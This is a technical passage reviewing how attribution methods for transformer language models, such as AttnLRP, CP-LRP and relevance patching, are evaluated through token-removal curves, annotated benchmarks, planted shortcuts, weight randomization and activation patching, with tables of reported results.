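On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with LOO is more than twice AttnLRP's, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger removal area. AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens whose removal hurts most, averaging 0.05 on the most relevant first curve against 0.22 for CP-LRP, while CP-LRP was better at finding the harmless ones, averaging 1.00 on the least relevant first curve against 0.88 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the correlations are nearly tied and CP-LRP has the larger area. The statement in the paper's introduction that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on removal metrics is therefore true only of SST.

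BERT has no gated feed-forward layers, so AttnLRP's gate rule could not help there. This explains only part of the difference from Llama 2, because on IMDB reviews AttnLRP's attention rule increased the removal area for Llama 2 even without the gate rule, but reduced it for BERT. The two experiments also used different models and removed tokens differently, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

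The most surprising result is in the bottom row of the table. The correlation is measured against LOO, yet LOO's own ranking has a smaller removal area than either LRP variant, and less than half of theirs on IMDB. The gap on IMDB may be partly because the curves removed blocks of 16 tokens to save time, while LOO scored tokens one by one. But LOO was also slightly behind on SST, where both tests used single tokens, so a method that predicts single deletions perfectly doesn't necessarily rank tokens best for removing many in succession.

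You et al. also tried freezing the attention weights in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, freezing them in the first five layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.26, but freezing them in the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from freezing all 12. The best single layer to freeze was the tenth, which gave 0.32. They conclude that propagation through the softmax harms the attributions mainly in the middle and late layers.

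The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Freezing the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30. Freezing only the last two lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but improved the removal area from 6.36 to 6.67.

The SST areas also fluctuate. Freezing every layer except the first gave 0.98, and freezing the first as well reduced it to 0.79. That drop of 0.19 is almost five times the 0.04 gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so the gap is probably too small to show which method is better. The difference in correlation on SST is much larger and harder to dismiss.

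### How the measures can reverse a ranking

Even a function of three inputs can produce the same kind of disagreement. Let f = ab + c, with a = 3, b = 4 and c = 8, so the output is 20. For the frozen rule, a is the gate.

| Method | a | b | c | Correlation with LOO | Removal area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 6 | 6 | 8 | −1.00 | 1.33 |
| Frozen rule | 0 | 12 | 8 | −0.19 | 0 |
| LOO | 12 | 12 | 8 | 1.00 | −1.33 |

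The frozen rule is closer to leave-one-out (LOO), but the half rule has the largest removal area, followed by the frozen rule and then LOO. The order on both measures was the same on SST.

LOO scores badly on the area because it counts the product twice. Removing either factor lowers the output by 12, so LOO ranks both above c. But once a is removed, the product is already zero, so removing b second doesn't change the output. The half rule ranks c first. Removing c lowers the output from 20 to 12, and the next removal lowers it to zero.

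This doesn't prove that products cause the reversal in BERT. If c were 2 instead of 8, the half rule would do better than the frozen rule on both measures, so the result depends on how much other evidence there is relative to the product.

Removal curves can't distinguish between the rules when the output is just a product. Removing either factor of 3 × 4 takes the output from 12 to 0, so every ranking has a removal area of zero. A removal test can only show how well a rule ranks the factors against other inputs, not whether a gate should get half of the credit or a tenth.

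### Evaluations from 2026

Jantsch and colleagues tested their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used about the same pair of curves under other names. "Disruption" is the probability of the correct next token after zeroing the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens, and "recovery" is the probability after zeroing all the others. Their total score is the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve. The tasks were completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD v2.0), and classifying 1,000 short IMDB reviews.

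| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient×Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The new method had the highest total on all three tasks, and the paper reports the same ordering on versions of Llama 2, Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GPT-2. The method's lead was largest on the reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On SQuAD, raw attention weights averaged over the model came close. An attention baseline did slightly better on disruption alone for Known 1000 and SQuAD, so the method's lead on those tasks comes from choosing tokens that are enough to keep the answer.

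The comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP, so it doesn't show whether the new method beats them. The closest substitute for that test is the sweep by Jantsch and colleagues, in which input scores were best when only part of the relevance went to the content path. Sending all of it there would freeze the attention weights and the gates, so the sweep agrees with the Llama 2 results, but it covers only one method and one kind of task.

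Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), who had not proposed either rule, got less clear-cut results in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They tested three transformers that take the activity of genes in a cell as input. Two of them, built on the language models Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, take a list of gene names ordered from most to least active. The third, scGPT, takes gene names and activity levels together. A simple classifier on top of each model predicted the cell type. The researchers then removed genes in order of relevance and tracked the logit of the predicted type.

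| Model | Random ranking | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | LRP with frozen attention | LRP with AttnLRP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.013 | −0.600 | 1.160 | 1.198 | 1.283 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.005 | −0.121 | 0.068 | 1.085 | 0.945 |
| scGPT | −0.008 | 0.268 | −1.576 | 4.948 | 5.140 |

AttnLRP's rule beat freezing by 7% on Pythia and 4% on scGPT but lost to it by 13% on Gemma2, the only one of the three models with gated feed-forward layers. Freezing's win there is unexpected, because Achtibat and colleagues had found that AttnLRP's advantage grew as models gained more nonlinear parts of this kind. Both LRP variants beat every gradient method on all three models, a more consistent result than either variant's lead over the other. Integrated Gradients nearly matched them on Pythia but did far worse than chance on scGPT.

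The single-cell researchers then used whichever attention rule had performed best on each model. This is a sensible way to choose a rule, but the winning score is no longer independent evidence for it. The researchers also have ties to earlier work on these methods. The first author previously worked on MambaLRP and RelP, and is at TU Berlin and the BIFOLD institute, as are some of the researchers behind AttnLRP.

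In the same study, another model predicted how a cell responds when one of its genes is altered. The choice of attention rule in its prediction module made little difference to the gene rankings, which correlated at 0.999 between the two rules when they came from the same cell and at 0.946 when they came from all the cells that the model processed together. Switching off the input that specifies the altered gene reduced the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance that LRP had assigned to this input correlated at 0.814 with the resulting changes in output. This is good evidence that LRP is faithful for one large, separate input, but such an input is easier to score than one word among hundreds.

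Lee and Millan Arias report a removal area of 1.77 for DynamicLRP and 1.69 for an existing LRP tool on VGG, an image network without attention, but the two were equal on a vision transformer. As with AttnLRP and Layer-wise Target Propagation, the people who ran the test had developed the method that came out ahead or level. Developers know how to set up their own method and may take less care with the baselines, although Achtibat and colleagues did tune the settings of several competitors. The only studies with mixed results were the two that did not propose a new rule.

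### Texts unlike anything in training

Removing half the words from a review produces unusual text, so the logit may drop because the model has lost evidence or because the input is strange. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they use the area between the two curves because Blücher and colleagues proposed it as a more robust measure. If the effect of the unusual input depends only on how many tokens are missing, it lowers both curves equally and leaves the area between them unchanged.

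The damage from removing tokens doesn't cancel out between methods if it depends on which tokens are missing. For example, many attention heads use the marker at the start of a text as an attention sink, so removing it could disrupt the model whatever the text is about. A method that ranks the marker first might then get a steep curve from this disruption alone. CP-LRP placed strong relevance on the marker in one example from Achtibat and colleagues.

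As a precaution, Jantsch and colleagues never removed special tokens on Known 1000. On the other two tasks, they removed tokens only from the paragraph or review, so that no broken sentence came just before the model's answer.

Another test, which You et al. list among the standard ones, retrains the model on texts with the tokens already missing. Retraining a large language model for every stage of a curve would take far too much compute, and the results would describe a different model from the one being explained.

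### The choice of replacement

Setting a token's embedding to zero leaves the token in the input. In a Llama-style attention layer without biases, the token's key and value become zero. Its attention score is then also zero, but the softmax still gives it some weight. Masking the token reduces that weight to zero.

The way a test removes a token can determine whether the token appears to raise or lower a head's output. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with match scores of 2 each and values of 10 and 9, so its output is 9.5. Masking the second token raises the output to 10, so by this test the token lowered the output by 0.5. Zeroing the token's embedding instead changes the weights to 0.881 and 0.119 and the output to 8.81, so by this test the token raised the output by 0.69.

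Achtibat and colleagues zeroed embeddings, while You and colleagues masked tokens, which may explain some of their disagreement. The area between curves is also meant to reduce sensitivity to the replacement, but it can't correct a change of sign like the one in the example. Repeating a test with several replacements would at least show whether the best-scoring method depends on which one is used. In a safety audit, the replacement should match the question. Masking a sentence reasonably approximates a prompt that never contained it, while substituting other text better tests what would have happened if the sentence had said something else.

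### Redundant tokens

Deleting one token at a time misses evidence that appears twice. Suppose a classifier adds 10 to its "negative" score if a review contains "terrible", "awful" or both, and 2 if it contains "slow". In a review with all three words, deleting either "terrible" or "awful" doesn't change the score because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives the words 0, 0 and 2, and "slow" appears to be the only word that mattered.

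Removal curves handle this better because they keep removing tokens after the first. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 have a removal area of 2, compared with −2 for LOO's scores. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 also have a correlation of −1 with LOO, so judging them by that correlation would mean rejecting the more useful explanation. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, and that this may be why CP-LRP's advantage in correlation nearly disappeared on IMDB. LOO's poor removal area on the same reviews is consistent with that.

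Keeping only the top tokens, as in the recovery test, is another partial answer. With "terrible" alone, the classifier still gives 10 of its original 12 points. But this test can't detect whether the attribution overlooked "awful". That would matter to an auditor who planned to delete the offending words and expected the behavior to stop. Such an auditor has to remove groups of words together, and the number of possible groups grows too quickly to try them all.

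### Models that train on missing tokens

The most thorough way to address the problem of strange inputs is to train the model on texts with missing tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that each token is replaced by a mask symbol. The model is therefore trained on texts missing a few, half or nearly all of their tokens, and it learns that the mask means "no information at this position". A tester can remove tokens with the same mask symbol and doesn't have to choose another replacement.

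The perturbation model in the single-cell study comes fairly close to this, because its pretraining masked 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 genes at a time and the later removal test also masked genes.

Even when a model is trained on random masks, some removals remain atypical. A random mask seldom hides all the emotional words in a review and nothing else, but the test removes exactly those words first if the attribution method is good. Redundant evidence also remains a problem, because a model trained on masked inputs may be especially good at inferring a missing word from its neighbors.

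The loss in capability seems moderate. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the developer has to choose this approach before training begins. An auditor who receives an ordinary next-token model has to work with removals that weren't part of its training.

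## Tests against annotated answers and randomized weights

Another kind of test leaves the text intact and checks whether the highest scores go to tokens that annotators marked in advance. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, an annotator can mark "keys" as the word that determines the verb's form, and an attribution passes if it gives the highest score to "keys".

Comparing attributions with annotated answers avoids unnatural inputs but assumes that the model uses the evidence a person would use. If the model relies on some other cue, a faithful attribution will fail the test. A good score is evidence of plausibility, and of faithfulness only if there is a separate reason to think the model depends on the marked tokens.

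Sarpong and Commey write that in ERASER, a benchmark of human-marked evidence for several language tasks, attribution methods that do well on tests of the model's behavior often miss the tokens that people marked. Either the methods are at fault or the models use different evidence from people, and the marks alone can't show which.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues built a test of this kind from about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each has one to four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb, all of the opposite number to the subject, like "cabinet" in the example. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the wrong form, and they scored only sentences where the model preferred the right one, which is some reason to believe that the models used the subject. The evidence is weaker for BERT, which predicts a missing verb from the whole sentence,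 so a later word such as "their" could also indicate the verb's number. GPT-2 and Llama received only the words before the verb.

They attributed the logit difference between the two verb forms to the input tokens and compared the scores with the subject in four ways. For example, the tokens "The", "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet" might get scores of 0.5, 3, 0.5, 0 and −1.

- The pointing game checks whether the subject is among the top two tokens. Here it is, so the result is 1.
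- The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the subject's position in the ranking, so it is also 1. If "keys" came second, it would be 0.5.
- Relevance mass is the subject's share of all positive relevance, 3 out of 4, or 0.75.
- Per-token accuracy expects a positive score for the subject and zero or less for every other token. Three of the five tokens comply, which gives 0.6.

Per-token accuracy turned out to be a poor measure. Random scores get 0.50, and only Gradient×Input did about as well or better, although it was far behind the best method on the other three measures for every model. Arras and colleagues concluded that the sign of a score doesn't separate the subject from the rest of the sentence. The other three measures mostly agree with each other within a model family. These are the mean reciprocal ranks, where "gradient size" means the length of the gradient at each token:

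| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient×Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| GPT2-small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

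The best method depends on the model family and the measure. AttnLRP is far ahead on both Llama models but comes third on both GPT-2 models, behind two methods that freeze the attention weights. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit ranks the subject highest, but CP-LRP gives it a slightly larger share of the positive relevance (0.37 against 0.34 on the small model).

Lapuschkin and Samek, who helped create this benchmark, were also the AttnLRP paper's corresponding authors. They had no incentive to find that AttnLRP loses on GPT-2, so that result is more credible than most comparisons by a method's developers.

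### Possible reasons for the reversal

Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between families, since the models' components are mostly similar. One difference is that Llama has gated feed-forward layers and GPT-2 doesn't. AttnLRP's gate rule helped in the removal tests on Llama 2 and could help here too. But AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT, which has no gates either, so gates can't be the whole explanation. The single-cell study is also evidence against it, because freezing attention did better there only on the model with gates. Nobody has tested the idea directly, for example by changing only the gate rule on this benchmark.

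The marker that Llama's tokenizer puts at the start of a text might also explain why the frozen methods do worse on Llama, though not why AttnLRP does worse on GPT-2. On Llama-3.2-1B, CP-LRP placed the subject of the sentence in the top two 69% of the time, but its mean reciprocal rank was 0.53. The subject therefore came first in at most 38% of the sentences and second, behind a single other token, in at least 31%. In the example heatmaps for this model, ALTI-Logit gave the start marker high relevance, and CP-LRP did the same in the earlier Llama 2 example. GPT-2's inputs apparently had no such marker, since the shortest had two tokens and the shortest Llama input had three. Leaving the marker out of the ranking would be an easy way to test this explanation.

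The BERT results also conflict with the removal tests. You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did on BERT sentiment classifiers, but here AttnLRP finds the subject more often than CP-LRP. Both results can be right because the tasks differ, but neither justifies a general recommendation for BERT.

### A labeling error

Arras and colleagues found a mistake in the labels of a similar benchmark, used in the 2023 paper that introduced ALTI-Logit. The labels marked the first subject in each sentence, even when that word belonged to a different verb. In "The guard knows that the keys are", they would mark "guard" instead of "keys". ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT2-small was about 0.60 in the 2023 paper and 0.81 with the new labels.

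That difference of 0.21 is larger than the gap between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model. Under the old labels, a method lost points for finding the right word, so its low score looked like a weakness. The new labels come from an automatic parser, so some are probably wrong too, although Arras and colleagues expect this to have little effect on how the methods compare.

### Finding the answer in a paragraph

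Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset in which the correct answer is a marked span of words in a paragraph. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and measured top-1 accuracy and overlap. Top-1 accuracy is how often the highest-scoring token lies inside the answer. Overlap is the number of tokens that are both in the answer and positively scored, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

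| Method | Mixtral 8x7b, top-1 | Mixtral 8x7b, overlap | Flan-T5-XL, top-1 | Flan-T5-XL, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
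| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AttnLRP outperforms CP-LRP by a wide margin on Mixtral but only slightly on Flan-T5-XL. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this difference to the architectures. They describe Flan-T5 as having only standard attention layers, while Mixtral adds gated feed-forward layers and expert routers. To check this, they applied CP-LRP's rules throughout Mixtral, then switched to AttnLRP's rules one operation at a time.

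| Rules used on Mixtral 8x7b | Top-1 accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP in attention and gates | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| AttnLRP in attention, gates and routers | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The attention rule accounts for 0.20 of the 0.46 improvement, the gate rule for 0.08, and the router rule for 0.18. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from replacing the gate and router rules that Achtibat and colleagues had themselves added to CP-LRP. These numbers depend on the order in which the rules were replaced, and nobody measured the router rule alone. In the same ablation on Flan-T5-XL, the attention rule raised accuracy from 0.90 to 0.94.

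It is unclear why a router rule should help find an answer. The router and the experts read the same token's vector, so splitting relevance between them can't move it to another position within that layer. The split can only change which components of the vector get relevance, which then affects the attention layers below. Another untested possibility is that the rule helps by losing relevance. Half goes to the router's weights, where the softmax may absorb most of it, which would make the path that skips the layer relatively more important.

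### How much the answer marks prove

Achtibat and colleagues present this as a test of plausibility. It assumes that a model relies only on the marked answer, which they acknowledge is untrue but consider good enough to show a trend.

Two examples from Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the overlap score can penalize faithful attributions. Asked which country Normandy is in, Mixtral answered "France". AttnLRP scored "France" highest, while CP-LRP scored "Normandy" highest, which the overlap score counts as a mistake. But the paragraph calls Normandy "a region in France", and a model could well use that name to locate the answer. In the other example, the answer was 18, and AttnLRP also gave positive and negative relevance to other numbers in the paragraph. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that this reflects how the model told similar facts apart. If so, those numbers belong in a faithful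 attribution, but the overlap score penalizes AttnLRP for including them.

Methods that follow attention weights also tend to find the annotated answer easily, because the model can copy it from the text. On SQuAD, AtMan reached an accuracy of 0.86 with Mixtral and overlapped the annotated answer better than AttnLRP did, but it did worse than a random ranking in the removal test on movie reviews with Llama 2. An auditor who chose AtMan for its SQuAD accuracy could be badly misled on a task where the evidence is spread across the text.

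### Planted shortcuts

One way to avoid guessing what a model relies on is to train it to rely on something known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT and LSTM classifiers for movie-review sentiment and toxic comments. They took real texts, inserted artificial tokens and set the labels according to those tokens. These altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut:

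- A single token decides the label.
- A token decides the label only if a particular context token is also present.
- Two tokens decide the label by their order.

They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new texts that all contained one, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The other words in those texts therefore couldn't have revealed the label, so the planted tokens must have been decisive. Human annotations can't prove that the words they mark were decisive for a model.

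On BERT, scoring each token by the length of its gradient found the planted tokens with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and 0.87 in the worst. Gradient×Input had a precision of only 0.29 to 0.59. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced precision about as much, to between 0.34 and 0.46. On the LSTMs, Gradient×Input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 when the shortcut included a context token.

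Bastings and colleagues didn't test LRP, so their ranking isn't direct evidence about the rules for gates and attention. The ranking also may not hold for newer models. Gradient size did well on BERT in the agreement test too, but it was close to chance on both Llama models.

The context-token shortcut would be a particularly good test for those rules because it is multiplicative by construction. The token that indicates the label has no effect without the context token, which acts as a gate. On the LSTMs, gradient size had a precision of about 0.5, which is what a method gets if it finds only one of the two tokens. A frozen rule could fail in the same way if the network implements the condition through its attention weights. There seems to be no published test of CP-LRP or AttnLRP on this design, although Arras and colleagues recommend synthetic tasks like it as a complement to their own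 benchmark.

Planted shortcuts are also unusually strong. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for covering only extreme cases and introduces a dataset with milder ones. A method that finds a token that fully determines the label may still miss one that only slightly influences it. Bastings and colleagues also tested only shortcuts made of particular words, because a reader would struggle to recognize a grammatical pattern from a dozen highlighted tokens.

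### Transformers compiled from programs

Planted shortcuts show which tokens matter but not how the network uses them. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights. The programmer knows what every attention head is for, so attributions can be checked against a correct answer for internal parts as well as for tokens.

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four compiled transformers, including one that reverses a list and one that sorts a list. On all four tasks, the method it tested ranked every query, key and value that the program used above the unused ones. That method isn't a form of LRP, and no published test seems to have applied LRP to compiled models.

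Such a test would be informative because the program specifies why a head attends where it does. CP-LRP would miss the contribution of the queries and keys, even in a head that only searches for a matching token. AttnLRP could also miss it if the head's softmax were saturated.

Passing a test on compiled transformers would prove less than failing one, because these models are smaller and tidier than trained ones. *Tracr* recommends treating success on them as "a minimum bar" instead of a full validation.

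### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs no annotated answers. A model's weights contain what it learned, so an explanation should change when someone replaces them with random numbers. The test randomizes one layer after another, starting at the output, and compares each new attribution with the original. If the attribution hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

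"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested attribution methods on image classifiers by randomizing the weights in their layers. Plain gradients changed as they should, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same picture however many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. Gradient×Input was harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores had changed so much that their correlation with the original scores dropped to zero.

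LRP's results depend on which propagation rule is used. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested three convolutional image networks and found that LRP rules keeping only positive contributions mostly ignore the later layers. They also proved, under fairly mild conditions, why this happens in deep networks.

Suppose a network has two neurons per layer, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. If all the relevance starts at the first output, the split is 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, 0.52 and 0.48 after two, and about 0.5002 and 0.4998 after five. Starting from the second output gives the same numbers in reverse, so after five layers the explanations for the two outputs are practically identical. Each layer averages the relevance further, and without negative shares, later layers can't undo the averaging.

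In the VGG-16 image classifier, this rule produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph of both animals. The common variant that gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones had the same problem. Variants with larger weights on both avoided it in some networks, but their maps were noisy.

This result does not apply to the epsilon rule, which AttnLRP uses for linear layers in language models, because that rule keeps negative contributions at full strength. In vision transformers, AttnLRP uses the gamma rule, which approaches the positive-only rule as gamma grows. Achtibat and colleagues set gamma to at most 0.25, and nobody seems to have checked whether values this small cause a similar loss.

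Other studies of VGG networks also found that LRP maps barely changed when weights were randomized. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomized. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers and compared maps from SplitLRP, an LRP variant, before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, but their SSIM, which compares small patches of two images, was only 0.45 to 0.56, so the same maps can pass or fail depending on the measure.

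### The case against the check

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that the randomization test is a bad way to rank methods. Several of them helped create LRP and so had a stake in the dispute, but their arguments can be checked independently.

Their main objection is that noisy maps score well on the test. They prove that SSIM tends to be lowest when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returns random scores would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass the test so easily.

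They also argue that a faithful explanation shouldn't change completely when the later layers are randomized, because the earlier layers stay intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whatever its weights. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large in magnitude as another group with the same number of activations, their theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of overtaking it in influence under random weights.

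Skip connections preserve even more of a network's behavior when weights are randomized. In the image network ResNet-34, which has skip connections, randomizing one late layer left the logits strongly correlated with their original values. The explanation stayed nearly the same because the network's behavior did. In tests that hid parts of images instead of randomizing weights, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the gradient methods that had passed the randomization test.

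These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps changed. But Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the explanation. Their arguments also don't fully explain the cat and dog example, which involved no randomization. The trained network's two logits used different final weights, yet their maps were almost identical. Shared features could explain some resemblance, but hardly maps this similar.

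### What is known for transformers

The evidence in this dispute comes almost entirely from convolutional image networks. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized a vision transformer but didn't test LRP. After randomization, one explanation still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, but the top-ranked tenths of the image in the two explanations overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. This agrees with the warning about similarity measures, but it doesn't show how AttnLRP and CP-LRP would perform.

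The objection about skip connections probably applies even more strongly to transformers, since the residual stream carries information past every block. Randomizing a single block might change the output very little, and a faithful attribution would then also change little. A simpler check for a language model is to keep the weights unchanged and compute the attribution for a different output token. If the scores for "are" and "is" look the same, the attribution can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

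Neither check would expose CP-LRP's main omission, which is that it gives the queries and keys no relevance. Randomizing the query and key weights changes the attention pattern, and therefore the share of relevance that each value receives. CP-LRP's scores would change as a result, so it would pass the randomization check.

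## Tests against interventions inside the model

Removing tokens from a prompt can test token scores, but not the scores of attention heads or neurons, which are inside the model. To test a component's score, researchers have to change the component while the model runs and see how the output changes. They usually do this with activation patching.

### Activation patching and two shortcuts

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one chosen respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". It also needs a metric L, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the original prompt again but overwrites the activation of one component, n, with its value from the other prompt (the patch prompt). The effect of the component is the change in the metric:

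Activation patching: c(n) = L(original prompt, with n set to n_patch) − L(original prompt)

If overwriting a head's output lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the head's effect is −3.

Each component needs its own run, which is slow. Jantsch and colleagues timed exact patching of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering dataset at about an hour and a half, against about two minutes for their own one-pass method. Attribution patching avoids the extra runs by using the true gradient to estimate every effect at once:

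Attribution patching: ĉ(n) = (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the first factor and replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient:

RelP: ĉ(n) = (n_patch − n_original) · ρ(n)

Here ρ(n) is the number that LRP multiplies an activation by to get its relevance. Both shortcuts take two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components. Researchers average the results over many pairs.

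Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list these rules for computing ρ in a transformer:

- Normalization layers: freeze the scale.
- Activation functions such as SiLU and GELU (the smooth activation in GPT-2): use the identity rule.
- Linear layers: use the ordinary gradient, or the epsilon or gamma rule.
- Gates: use the half rule.
- Attention: freeze the attention weights.

The paper's own experiments left out the last rule and used the true gradient through attention, but this is mentioned only in an appendix.

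The estimates can differ for the gated neuron from earlier, which has a gate input of 2, a signal of 3 and an output of 5.28. Suppose the metric is the neuron's output and the patch prompt sets one or both inputs to zero.

| Input set to zero | True change | Attribution patching | RelP with the half rule | RelP with a frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate input | −5.28 | −6.54 | −2.64 | 0 |
| Signal | −5.28 | −5.28 | −2.64 | −5.28 |
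| Both | −5.28 | −11.83 | −5.28 | −5.28 |

The half rule is exact when both inputs go to zero together and gives half the true effect when only one does. Both inputs are computed from the same residual stream, so patching an earlier component will often change both. But the half rule will understate the effect of a component that acts only on the gate.

### Eight models and one sentence pattern

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification, a standard task in circuit research. A typical prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The patch prompt swaps the two names throughout, so the right answer becomes "John". They built 100 such prompt pairs and used the difference between the two names' logits as the metric. They measured how well each shortcut's estimates correlated with the results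 of exact patching.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs, attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
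| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The largest improvement was for feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was close to zero for attribution patching and high for RelP. Averaged over the eight models, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.93 for feed-forward outputs, but only from 0.82 to 0.91 for attention outputs, and much of that smaller gain came from GPT-2 Large.

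GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated layers, and the experiments used no attention rule. In those five models, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only in freezing the normalization scale and applying the identity rule to GELU. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test these two rules separately. Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching improved little in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, so the identity rule may explain more of RelP's advantage than is usually thought.

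The weakest results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Its residual-stream correlation is 0.549, so a linear fit to RelP's estimates would explain only about 30% of the variation in the true effects. This correlation also falls with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2 families. Three families are too few to establish a trend, but a continued decline would matter because auditors mostly care about much larger models.

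A correlation is also unaffected by scale. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1, so these results support RelP more for ranking components than for measuring their effects.

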